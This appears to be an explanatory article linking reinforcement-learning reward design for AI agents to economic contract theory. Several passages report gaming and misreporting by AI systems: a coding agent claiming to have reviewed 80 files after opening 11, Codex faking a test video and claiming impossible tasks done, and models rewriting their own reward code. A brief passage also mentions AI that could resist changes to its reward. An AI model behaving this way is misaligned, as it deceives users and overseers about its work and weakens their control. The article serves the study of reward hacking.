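# Incentive design for learned agents whose rewards are imperfect proxies for task completion

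## What does it mean to design incentives for a learned agent?

A learned agent is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most are now large language models that can use tools to open files, run code and work through a task in many steps before returning a result. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Designing incentives for a learned agent means choosing what the reward depends on. This is hard because the grader has access to only part of what happened. Economists recognise the same difficulty in human work, where one party (the principal) delegates a job to another (the agent) and can pay only for what it observes.

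Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune in July 2026 about a user who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to review, asking it to flag the issues in each and fix what it could. The agent opened only 11 of them but claimed to have finished all 80 and supplied a full report to back this up (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). Russell was passing on one user's experience, and the article includes no log of the session, so the case can illustrate the problem but can't establish how common it is.

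The task the user intended was to read 80 files and repair them where possible. The agent's effort was the work that made real progress on that task, at most 11 files' worth. Writing the final report doesn't count as effort, however long the report was. In the report, the agent claimed 80 files. There is no grader's score in this example because the agent wasn't being trained at the time. It had been graded earlier, on other tasks, and that grading helped form the habits the user encountered.

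Suppose this job were a training task scored by one of two simple graders. The first scores the share of files that the agent claims in its final report to have handled. The second uses the log to score the share of files that the agent opened.

| Attempt | Score from the report | Score from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 80 files, reports 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opens 11 files, reports 80 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
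| Opens 11 files, reports 11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The grader that reads the report gives the finished job and the false claim the same score, and marks down only the honest report of unfinished work. The grader that reads the log detects the shortfall but scores the honest and false reports equally. An agent could also satisfy the log grader just by opening and closing every file, so neither grader measures whether the task was done as the user meant it.

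### How a reward becomes behaviour

A language model assigns probabilities to what it might write next, and an attempt is one sample from those probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the training step to one expression:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it does $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient term is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that $a$ becomes more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes $a$ more likely when $\Psi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The expression does not depend on why the attempt scored well. The agent receives no payment that it could save or spend, and the update works even if the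 agent does not represent the reward at all.

Agents that take many steps usually receive one reward, at the end. In Lambert's description, the model alternates between taking actions and observing the results from its tools, a grader scores the completed attempt, and that single score is used to update the model. So if an agent carefully reads 11 files, claims to have read 80, and passes, training credits both the careful reading and the false claim.

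What counts as "good" depends on a comparison. In group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and training converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Attempts above the group's average get a positive advantage, and attempts below it get a negative one. If the three attempts in the table form a group, the advantages under the grader that reads the report are +0.71 for the finished job, +0.71 for the false claim and −1.41 for the honest admission. Training then makes the false claim more likely, with the same weight as the finished job, and makes the honest admission less likely, with twice that weight. Under the grader that reads the log, the advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training makes both the false claim and the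 honest admission less likely.

Real groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question on about 144,000 mathematics questions, and the trained model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Group size matters for rare behaviour. With a pass/fail grader, the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ when a fraction $p$ of the group passes. If one attempt in 64 passes, its advantage is about +7.9, against −0.13 for each of the others. That is what a developer wants when the lone success is a real solution to a hard problem. But a trick that fools the grader gets the same large push on the first occasion it works. (Two things soften this: most implementations clip the size of each update, and some variants leave out the division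 by the standard deviation.)

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The advantages are also zero once every attempt claims 80 files and the grader accepts every claim. Further training on that task then neither reinforces nor discourages the false claims, so they persist.

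The remaining piece is the KL penalty. Developers start from a model that already writes sensibly, and they don't want the pursuit of reward to wreck it. So they subtract a charge for moving away from a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the new model's own outputs, of the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is large when the new model often produces outputs that the reference model almost never did. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

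The choice of $\beta$ can greatly change how often the model fools the grader. Suppose the reference model uses a grader-fooling trick in one attempt in a thousand, and the trick earns one point more than anything else the model does. The best policy uses the trick about 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. These rates are for fully optimised policies, which a real training run may never reach. The penalty also holds back useful skills that are rare in the reference model, which may include reading all 80 files.

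Many developers have recently dropped the penalty when training models to reason. Lambert cites Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples and gives two reasons for the change. Training runs had grown longer, and rewards based on checking an answer were less prone to exploitation than rewards from a learned model of human preferences. The second reason is a good one for mathematics with known answers, but it applies less well to long tasks in which the grader has to rely on the agent's own account.

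### Proxies and what they produce

A proxy is a measurable quantity that training rewards in place of the actual goal. Both columns of the table are proxies. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players without needing to finish the race.

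DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the bonus for each move equals the change in some fixed measure of the agent's position. Under a potential-based reward, a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall (ignoring any discounting of later rewards), whereas the CoastRunners targets rewarded the boat again on every lap.

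An imperfect proxy can lead an agent to do far too much of the wrong thing, as the boat agent did, or too little of the right thing, as the coding agent did. But imperfect proxies often work well, as Clark and Amodei acknowledge.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of completing the task, whether or not the agent intends to cheat. The circling boat is an example. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a language model case similar to the 80 files. In one of a series of training environments, a model could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. Models that learned to do this sometimes went on, without further training, to rewrite the code that computed their own reward. This happened in 45 of 32,768 trials, compared with none of 100,000 for a model that had not been trained on the series. The set-up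 was artificial, and the researchers had designed the earlier environments to reward dishonesty.

Premature stopping is a narrower term for when an agent ends its work before the task is complete although it could have continued. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) recalls that the coding agent he first used, in February 2025, would often declare a task finished when it had barely begun. A false completion claim is a report that the task is done when it is not. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible software tasks, including a request to modify code that did not exist. Lynch's agent both stopped early and made a false claim, but either can happen without the other. An agent that stops at file 11 and says so has stopped prematurely without making a false claim. Codex made a false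 claim about the nonexistent code, but it did not stop prematurely, because no further work could have completed the task.

These complaints are weak evidence about rewards in particular. Lynch blames the software that connects a model to files and commands more than the model itself. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the tool stopped reasoning early and took the easiest option. Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Anecdotes like these are separate from measured rates of early stopping and experiments on its causes.

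### What the designer decides

A reward designer has to decide what to measure, how strongly to reward it, and how to handle reports that nobody can check.

A designer can't fully specify what to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Real contracts leave gaps because their drafters can't foresee every circumstance, because drafting is expensive, and because a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Rewards leave gaps for similar reasons, and the paper concludes that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". It also notes that a human worker has interests of their own, which a wage has to counteract, whereas an AI agent has, in principle, only the goal its designer supplies. A conflict still arises when the reward as written differs from what the designer values,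 because the behaviour that scores best is then not the behaviour that helps most. Economists study a related problem called moral hazard, in which the person paying can't observe the worker's effort.

In the penalised objective above, how strongly the measure is rewarded depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels their scale, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves every advantage unchanged. The designer then sets the strength through $\beta$ and through the weights inside the reward, for instance a point for passing the tests against a small deduction for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes. A stronger reward is not always better. Lambert describes how, with a learned reward model as the grader, the score keeps rising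 during training while real quality rises for a time and then falls.

Reports are awkward to use because the agent writes them as part of the attempt, so training shapes them too. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After some wrong answers, it named a plausible change, said it had confirmed this with a test, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the video came from an artificial browser environment built to fake the result. Luu still thought the exercise had saved a lot of time, because the next candidate was correct. A designer can leave such reports out of the reward, but then training does not directly favour true reports over false ones. The designer can also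 count them without verification, as in the first column of the table, check some of them, or reward the agent for admitting what it left undone.

### Whether a machine has effort to spend

In the economics of delegation, workers would rather not exert effort, because it tires them or takes up their time, and the wage has to compensate them for it. A language model doesn't get tired, however many tokens it generates, so on this view of effort, "lazy" describes an agent only by analogy with people.

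Agents do expend effort in the sense that they use steps, tokens and checks, and somebody pays for the computing. Some open models have a low, medium or high setting for "reasoning effort". The cost of computing can also affect training. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough, and that developers then pushed for concision to contain the cost. Where they pushed too far, they got models that quietly did less than users had asked. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, told Fortune that developers train models to solve problems without using much computation. These are explanations, not experimental results. Length is also a poor measure of effort, as in the case of the full report on 80 files, most of which the agent had not opened.

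It remains open whether a trained agent behaves as though it would rather avoid work, as the economic models require. If an agent stops at file 11 because training penalized every token, it should continue past that point when developers retrain it without the penalty. If it stops there because a confident report scored as well as finishing the work, it should keep stopping early until the grader checks the files.

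## What does economics say about rewarding work that is imperfectly measured?

Suppose a client hires a person to review the 80 files. She can base the reviewer's pay only on what she can see, such as his report, a log and any bugs that turn up later. How she should set his pay depends a good deal on what is wrong with these measures.

### The hidden-action model

In the basic model, the principal offers a contract that sets the pay $w(x)$ for each possible result $x$. The agent accepts or walks away. If he accepts, he picks an effort level $e$ at a private cost $C(e)$, luck plays its part, and the principal sees $x$ but not $e$. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, writes her problem as

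$$\max_{w,\,e}\ \mathbb{E}[x - w(x) \mid e]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[u(w(x)) \mid e] - C(e) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[u(w(x)) \mid e'] - C(e') \quad \text{for every other effort } e'$$

$$\mathbb{E}[u(w(x)) \mid e] - C(e) \ \ge\ \bar{U}$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility from money and $\bar{U}$ is the utility he could get elsewhere. The upper constraint, incentive compatibility, requires the effort the principal is counting on to be the agent's own best choice under the contract. The lower constraint, participation, requires the job to be worth taking, so the principal has to compensate the agent for any extra effort or risk the contract imposes on him.

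Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give a simple example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. An agent can do nothing, which produces nothing, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Moderate work is equally likely to produce a modest result, worth 1 to the principal, or a good one, worth 7. Hard work raises the chance of the good result to five in six. Suppose the principal pays 1 for a modest result and 3 for a good one. After his costs, the agent earns 1 on average from moderate work and only 0.67 from hard work, so he works moderately and she keeps 2 on average. If she stops paying for modest results, he earns 0.5 on average from either level of effort. On the usual assumption that the agent settles ties in the principal's favour, he works hard and she keeps 3.5 on average, the most that any contract can give her.

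Paying for a modest result was therefore counterproductive. Modest results are more common under moderate work, so the payment made moderate work more attractive.

### Which measurements are worth paying for

That example follows a general rule. When the principal wants high effort rather than low, the best contract satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

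where $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants belonging to the participation and incentive constraints. For an agent who dislikes risk, pay is higher where the result is stronger evidence of high effort. Holmström calls this surprising, because in the model the principal already knows which effort her contract will produce and has nothing left to infer. The contract nevertheless has the form that a statistician would choose.

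Now suppose the principal can get a second signal, $y$, for free. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability* (his early papers drop the umlaut), proved that using it makes both parties better off if and only if it carries information about effort that $x$ lacks. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Formally, $y$ is worthless when the joint probability splits into two factors,

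$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x, y)\, h(x \mid e)$$

because effort then appears only in the factor that contains $x$ alone.

His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run before a part fails. The owner sees only the running time, and a part that the repairman doesn't control may also fail. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays more for the same running time when it was the part he doesn't control. In accident insurance, by contrast, if care affects whether an accident happens but not how bad it is, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the damage, because the size of the loss carries no further information about care.

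Even a very noisy signal does more good than harm if the principal makes pay depend on it only slightly. As that dependence shrinks, the improvement in incentives shrinks in proportion, but the added risk shrinks much faster. The theorem assumes the signal is free, however, and doesn't show how much it is worth. It can also fail if the principal has committed to using only simple contracts, such as linear ones. And it applies to an agent with a single kind of effort. When there are several kinds, paying for a measure can be a mistake even if the measure is accurate.

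### How strongly to pay

To find the best incentive strength, economists usually work with a special case. Let the result be effort plus noise, $x = e + \varepsilon$, where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $s$. The principal pays a share $\alpha$ of the result plus a fixed amount $\beta$. Effort costs $ce^2/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and $r$ measures the agent's aversion to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a form of utility under which the agent values such a contract exactly as he would value a certain payment of

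$$\alpha e + \beta - \frac{c e^2}{2} - \frac{r \alpha^2 s}{2}$$

The first two terms are his expected pay, and the third is the cost of his effort. The last term is a discount for risk. His pay has variance $\alpha^2 s$, and he would give up $r/2$ in expected pay for each unit of variance removed.

An extra unit of effort earns him $\alpha$ and costs him $ce$, so he stops at $e = \alpha/c$. The principal expects to keep $(1-\alpha)e - \beta$. When we add the two parties' payoffs, $\beta$ drops out, since it only moves money between them, and the joint surplus is

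$$\frac{\alpha}{c} - \frac{\alpha^2}{2c} - \frac{r \alpha^2 s}{2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $1/c - \alpha/c - rs\alpha = 0$, and therefore

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + rcs}$$

If the agent were risk-neutral or the measure had no noise, the share $\alpha$ would be 1 and the agent would receive the full value of every extra unit he produced. Risk aversion and noise lower the share because they increase what the principal must pay the agent to bear the risk that comes with a higher $\alpha$. The cost parameter $c$ matters because raising the share by one unit raises effort by $1/c$. When $c$ is large, the principal pays for a lot of risk and gets little effort.

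With $r = c = 1$, the results for two levels of noise are:

| Noise variance $s$ | Best share | Effort | Joint surplus | Joint surplus if the share were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

If the principal could see effort and pay for it directly, effort would be 1 and the surplus 0.5. Because effort is hidden, the less noisy job yields only half of that surplus and the noisier job only a fifth.

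A risk-neutral agent ($r = 0$) should get a share of 1 however noisy the result is. In effect he buys the job, paying a fixed fee up front and keeping all he produces. Many agents couldn't afford the fee. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies contracts without one and finds that, when effort costs rise with the square of effort, the principal should pay half of what the work is worth to her. The share is again 0.5, but here the reason is that she would also have to pay a higher rate on the effort she was already getting. It stays at 0.5 when $s$ rises to 4, because noise doesn't matter to risk-neutral parties.

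### Work that nobody measures

Most jobs have parts that are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests cover. A log records whether the reviewer opened each of the 80 files, but nothing records how well he read them.

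Let $e_1$ be effort on the measured task and $e_2$ effort on the unmeasured one. The two compete if doing more of one makes the other more costly at the margin, as happens when both draw on the same working day. A simple cost function with this property is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2 + k\,e_1 e_2 - (e_1 + e_2)$$

where $k$ sets how strongly they compete. The final term is there because Holmstrom and Milgrom, unlike most earlier theorists, allow that people like working up to a point. Without some such term, nobody would ever do the unmeasured task. If the principal pays a share $\alpha$ on the measured task only, and $k = 0.5$, the agent's best choices are $e_1 = (2 + 4\alpha)/3$ and $e_2 = (2 - 2\alpha)/3$.

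| Share paid on the measured task | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

Going from no incentive to a share of 0.5 doubles measured performance but halves the unmeasured work. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth twice as much to the principal as a unit of measured work, the total value of the job is 2 in every row of the table. The higher share then raises the agent's costs without increasing that value, though a principal who looked only at measured performance would think the scheme a success.

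Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best share, which reduces in this example to

$$\alpha^* = \frac{p_1 - k\,p_2}{1 + rs(1 - k^2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the values of a unit of each kind of effort. Take $r = s = p_1 = 1$. If the tasks don't compete ($k = 0$), the share is 0.5, as in the single-task model. With $k = 0.5$ and equal values it drops to 0.29, and when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much it drops to zero. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative share, but an agent can usually lower his own score at no cost, so the principal can do no better than zero. Better measurement of the first task doesn't help here, since the noise $s$ appears only in the denominator. A perfectly measured and useful activity can deserve no reward at all.

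Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is exactly optimal, even for a risk-neutral agent, under a stricter set of conditions:

- The agent's cost depends only on his total effort, so that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.
- The unmeasured task is essential, and the job is worth nothing without it.
- The agent will do some work for a fixed wage and, being indifferent about how to divide it, divides it as the principal asks.

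Under these conditions, any positive share leads the agent to put all his effort into the measured task. The proof depends heavily on the last condition, because a fixed wage would be pointless if the agent did nothing without an incentive.

Holmström notes that if the principal has even a poor measure of the second task, she can pay for both tasks at the same rate, set low enough to limit the harm from noise in the poor measure. She can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. If the tasks help each other ($k$ below zero), she should pay more for the measured one than the single-task formula gives. If the agent can raise the score without accomplishing anything else, as when managers at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without their customers' knowledge, she has another reason to weaken the incentive.

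Pay in some industries fits the theory. In American fast food, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee owns the long-run value of the store and will look after it even with strong incentives to sell, but an employed manager might not. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring an individual's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. But firms chose these arrangements, and other differences between the jobs may explain part of the pattern.

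### Shared results

Measurement can also fail because several people produce one result and nobody can tell who contributed what. Holmström analysed this case in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose four partners each choose an effort $e$ at a cost of $e^2/2$, their output is the sum of their efforts, and they split it equally. An extra unit of effort by one partner adds 1 to the output but only 0.25 to his own income, so he stops at 0.25, although the efficient level is 1. Their joint surplus is 0.875 instead of 2, even without noise or risk aversion.

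Changing the shares won't fix this, because each partner chooses the efficient effort only if he gains the full value of his last unit of effort, and the partners can't all have a 100% share of the same output. Holmström proved that efficient effort can't be an equilibrium under any rule that always pays the partners exactly what the team produces. A rule that sometimes withholds money can solve the problem if the partners share everything when output reaches the efficient level and get nothing when it falls short, so that one person's slacking costs everyone their pay. Someone outside the team must keep the withheld money for the threat to be credible, since the partners would otherwise agree to share it. Output must also be predictable, because with noise the team could lose everything through bad luck.

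Dütting and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a project that either succeeds or fails. The smallest share of the reward that keeps an agent working is his cost divided by the amount his effort adds to the probability of success. If his work costs 0.06 and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, he needs a share of 0.2. If the others' work has already raised it to 0.7, his effort adds only 0.1 and he needs a share of 0.6, because he is likely to be paid whether he works or not. Two agents in that second position would together need 120% of the reward.

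### When the principal doesn't know what the agent can do

The examples so far have mostly used straight-line pay, which isn't obviously the best choice. The economist James Mirrlees showed that, with normally distributed noise, the principal can get as close as she likes to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and severely punishing extremely bad results. Results that bad are overwhelming evidence of shirking, and a hard-working agent almost never gets them. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic and attributes the problem to the assumption that the agent chooses his effort only once. Real agents adjust their effort as they see how they are doing. A salesperson with a monthly target will hold sales back for the next month once the bonus is either safe or out of reach. A flat commission always pays him the same for the next sale, so he has no reason to delay it.

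Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, gives a different justification for linear contracts. In his model, the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent but suspects that there are others, and has no idea what they are or how likely they are. She judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

Suppose the principal pays the agent a third of output and knows of one action that leaves him 400 on average after his costs. He might do something else she hasn't thought of, but only if it also leaves him at least 400. His pay must then average at least 400, and since she keeps two units for every one he gets, she averages at least 800. To fill in Carroll's example, suppose the known action produces 1,800 and costs the agent 200. She would keep 1,200 if he took it, compared with 800 in the worst case.

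If she replaces the share with a bonus of 600 for any output of 900 or more, the known action still leaves him 400 and her 1,200. But he may also have a costless gamble that produces exactly 900 slightly more than two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays him slightly more than 400 on average, so he takes it, and she ends up with about 200 because the bonus, unlike the share, doesn't tie his gain to hers.

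Carroll proves that no contract of any shape has a better guarantee than the best linear one. When the principal knows of only one action, the best share is the square root of the ratio of its cost to its output, which is exactly a third for these numbers. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that she can improve the guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, by drawing at random from a set of linear contracts and offering the one she draws.

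A principal who knows the agent's options can earn less by using a linear contract. In the example with the modest and good results, the best linear contract earns her 3, while the optimal contract earns 3.5. Dütting and colleagues report that the ratio of the optimal contract's payoff to the best linear contract's can be as large as the number of actions. Whether the robust contract is worth this loss depends on how much weight the principal gives to the worst case, and Carroll assumes that she judges contracts only by their worst case.

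Carroll also assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that pay can't go below zero and, most importantly for imperfect proxies, that the principal observes output itself. The guarantee works because the agent gets a share of what the principal values. If the agent got a share of a proxy instead, the contract would guarantee a minimum level of the proxy but not of output.

### Two studies of people

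Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) is the best-known test of whether people respond to such incentives at work. Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995, with a guaranteed minimum close to the old wage. Lazear followed about 3,000 workers over 19 months. Because the change reached different places at different times, he could compare each worker's output before and after it while allowing for general trends. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this increase came from the same people installing more windscreens, and much of the rest came from the scheme attracting and keeping faster installers. Pay for a given worker rose by around 10%, and the company's profits also rose.

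The within-worker gain supports the prediction that effort rises with the share. The change in the workforce is a separate effect, which the hidden-action model leaves out because it assumes a single, given agent. Lazear's study doesn't test the trade-off between risk and incentives, because he compared two pay schemes for one job rather than jobs with different amounts of noise, and the guaranteed minimum protected the installers from most of the risk. The study doesn't refute the multitask model either. Windscreens are easy to count, and bad installations tend to show up quickly as broken glass. Safelite could trace each bad installation to the installer, who had to replace the windscreen in his own time and pay for the glass. So the piece rate came with a good measure of quality, the condition under which Holmstrom and Milgrom expect piece rates to work.

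Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a case where the standard prediction fails. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test of the IQ type. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part. The researchers assigned the students to four groups of 40 and offered each group a different amount per correct answer:

| Payment per correct answer (shekels) | Average correct answers |
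|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, 180 secondary-school pupils collected for charity in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. The researchers paid other pairs a percentage of what they collected, using research funds. Pairs paid 1% collected 154 shekels on average, and pairs paid 10% collected 219.

In the linear model effort is $\alpha/c$, so a small payment should have a small positive effect. Adding enjoyment of the work to the model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do, doesn't remove the conflict with the results, because a reward on the only task available should still never reduce effort on it. The mistake seems to be assuming that a payment leaves the agent's other motives unchanged. Students who had been doing their best because someone asked them to may have seen a tenth of a shekel as the going rate and reduced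 their effort to match. The experiments don't establish this explanation, since Gneezy and Rustichini measured performance and not what the students thought the payment meant. In the test, performance dropped only with the low payment, and both larger payments produced better results than no payment. These were short, one-off tasks with small stakes, so they are weak evidence about a career or a salary. They do show that, for people, introducing a weak incentive can be a different kind of change from strengthening an existing one.

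## Which of these results hold when the payment is a reward signal?

Suppose a developer trains a model to review the 80 files, with a reward in place of the client's wage. The developer still sees a report, a log and any later bugs, but not how carefully the model read, so the hidden-action problem remains. But much of the economic solution changes, because a reward is a number used in training, not money the developer could have kept.

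| Part of the model | With a wage | With a reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of paying | Comes out of the principal's gain | None |
| Taking part | The agent can refuse | The agent cannot refuse |
| Risk | The agent needs compensation for it | A maximiser of expected reward ignores it |
| Noise in the measure | Weakens the best incentive | Raises the number of attempts that training needs |
| Incentive strength | Pay relative to the agent's cost of effort | Reward relative to a penalty or another part of the reward |
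| Extra signals | Useful if they carry information about effort | Useful on the same condition |
| Unmeasured work | Suffers when the principal pays for measured work | Suffers in the same way |

### Rents, refusal and risk

In the example from Dütting and colleagues, the principal got the agent to work hard by paying him 3 for a good result. This left him with 0.5 more on average than his effort cost him, a surplus economists call a rent, and left her with 3.5. She couldn't recover the rent by charging him a fee because his pay could not go below zero.

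If the 3 is a reward, and training subtracts 1 for moderate work and 2 for hard work, the agent makes the same choice. But the developer keeps the full value of the result, which averages 6 (or 4, if the effort is computing that she has to buy). A reward of 30 would also produce hard work and cost her no more than a reward of 3. Zuo's rule that the principal should pay half of what the work is worth no longer applies, because it came from the principal wanting to save on pay. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this correspondence between contracts and rewards in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The principal's utility depends on both the outcome and the payment in the contract version, but only on the outcome in their version for language models.

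The participation constraint doesn't apply either. A model can't turn down a training run for a better offer elsewhere, so nothing corresponds to the agent's outside utility $\bar{U}$. The fixed part of the wage also has no purpose, because adding the same constant to the reward of every attempt doesn't change which attempts score best. (A positive constant added at every step is different, since it favours longer attempts.) A similar constraint could apply to much more capable systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss "strongly strategic" AI that could resist changes to its reward, and speculate that designers might have to compensate it for accepting them, as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms.

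Risk matters to a worker because he has bills to pay, but an agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. In the economic model, the best contract for such an agent is in effect to sell it the job, however noisy the measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for an AI is to give it the true human utility function, which the designer doesn't know how to write down. They propose getting closer to it by using broader measures. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the size of the network, for advertising revenue and for avoiding bad publicity.

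### What noise costs instead

Tagging one photograph differently has almost no effect on a network's advertising revenue, which changes for many other reasons. This noise doesn't matter to a risk-neutral agent, but training would need an enormous number of attempts to detect the effect.

If a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, an approach that succeeds with probability $p$ passes with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. Better approaches still pass more often, so the best policy doesn't change. But approaches that succeed 50% and 60% of the time now pass 50% and 56% of the time, and separating them with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many attempts as with a perfect grader.

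This works only if the errors are unrelated to what the agent does. If the grader consistently accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, more attempts just give training more chances to find it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states when this makes things worse. Let $p$ now be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and let $q$ be the share of those that are hacks, so that a fraction $p(1-q)$ of all answers is both accepted and correct. This fraction falls while acceptance rises if

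$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots denote rates of change during training. One set of simulations in the paper starts with two thirds of answers accepted and half of those hacked, so that a third are correct. If acceptance then rose to 80% and the hacked share to 60%, the grader's score would improve while correct answers fell to 32%.

The simulations used a small artificial learning problem, not a language model. Runs that started with the same $p$ and $q$ had different outcomes depending on the features of the rejected answers. In one setting correctness soon declined, and in another it rose along with the score throughout. So a developer can't predict from acceptance and the current rate of hacking alone whether further training will help.

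### Why a reward has no size of its own

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $k$ doesn't change which policy is best, because

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,r] = k\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$$

and the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest multiple of it. With the simplest training rule, larger rewards produce larger steps, so they can change how fast the model learns but not where the optimum lies.

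Wages are different because the worker dislikes effort, and that dislike doesn't grow with his pay. In the linear model he chooses effort $\alpha/c$, so doubling his share $\alpha$ doubles his effort. For a learned agent, the strength of an incentive is meaningful only if the developer supplies a counterpart to $c$, such as a KL penalty, a length penalty or a competing term in the reward.

With a KL penalty, the odds between two answers $A$ and $B$ under the best policy are

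$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers game the grader and the rest are honest, and that a gaming answer scores 1 point higher than an honest one.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Gaming answers under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
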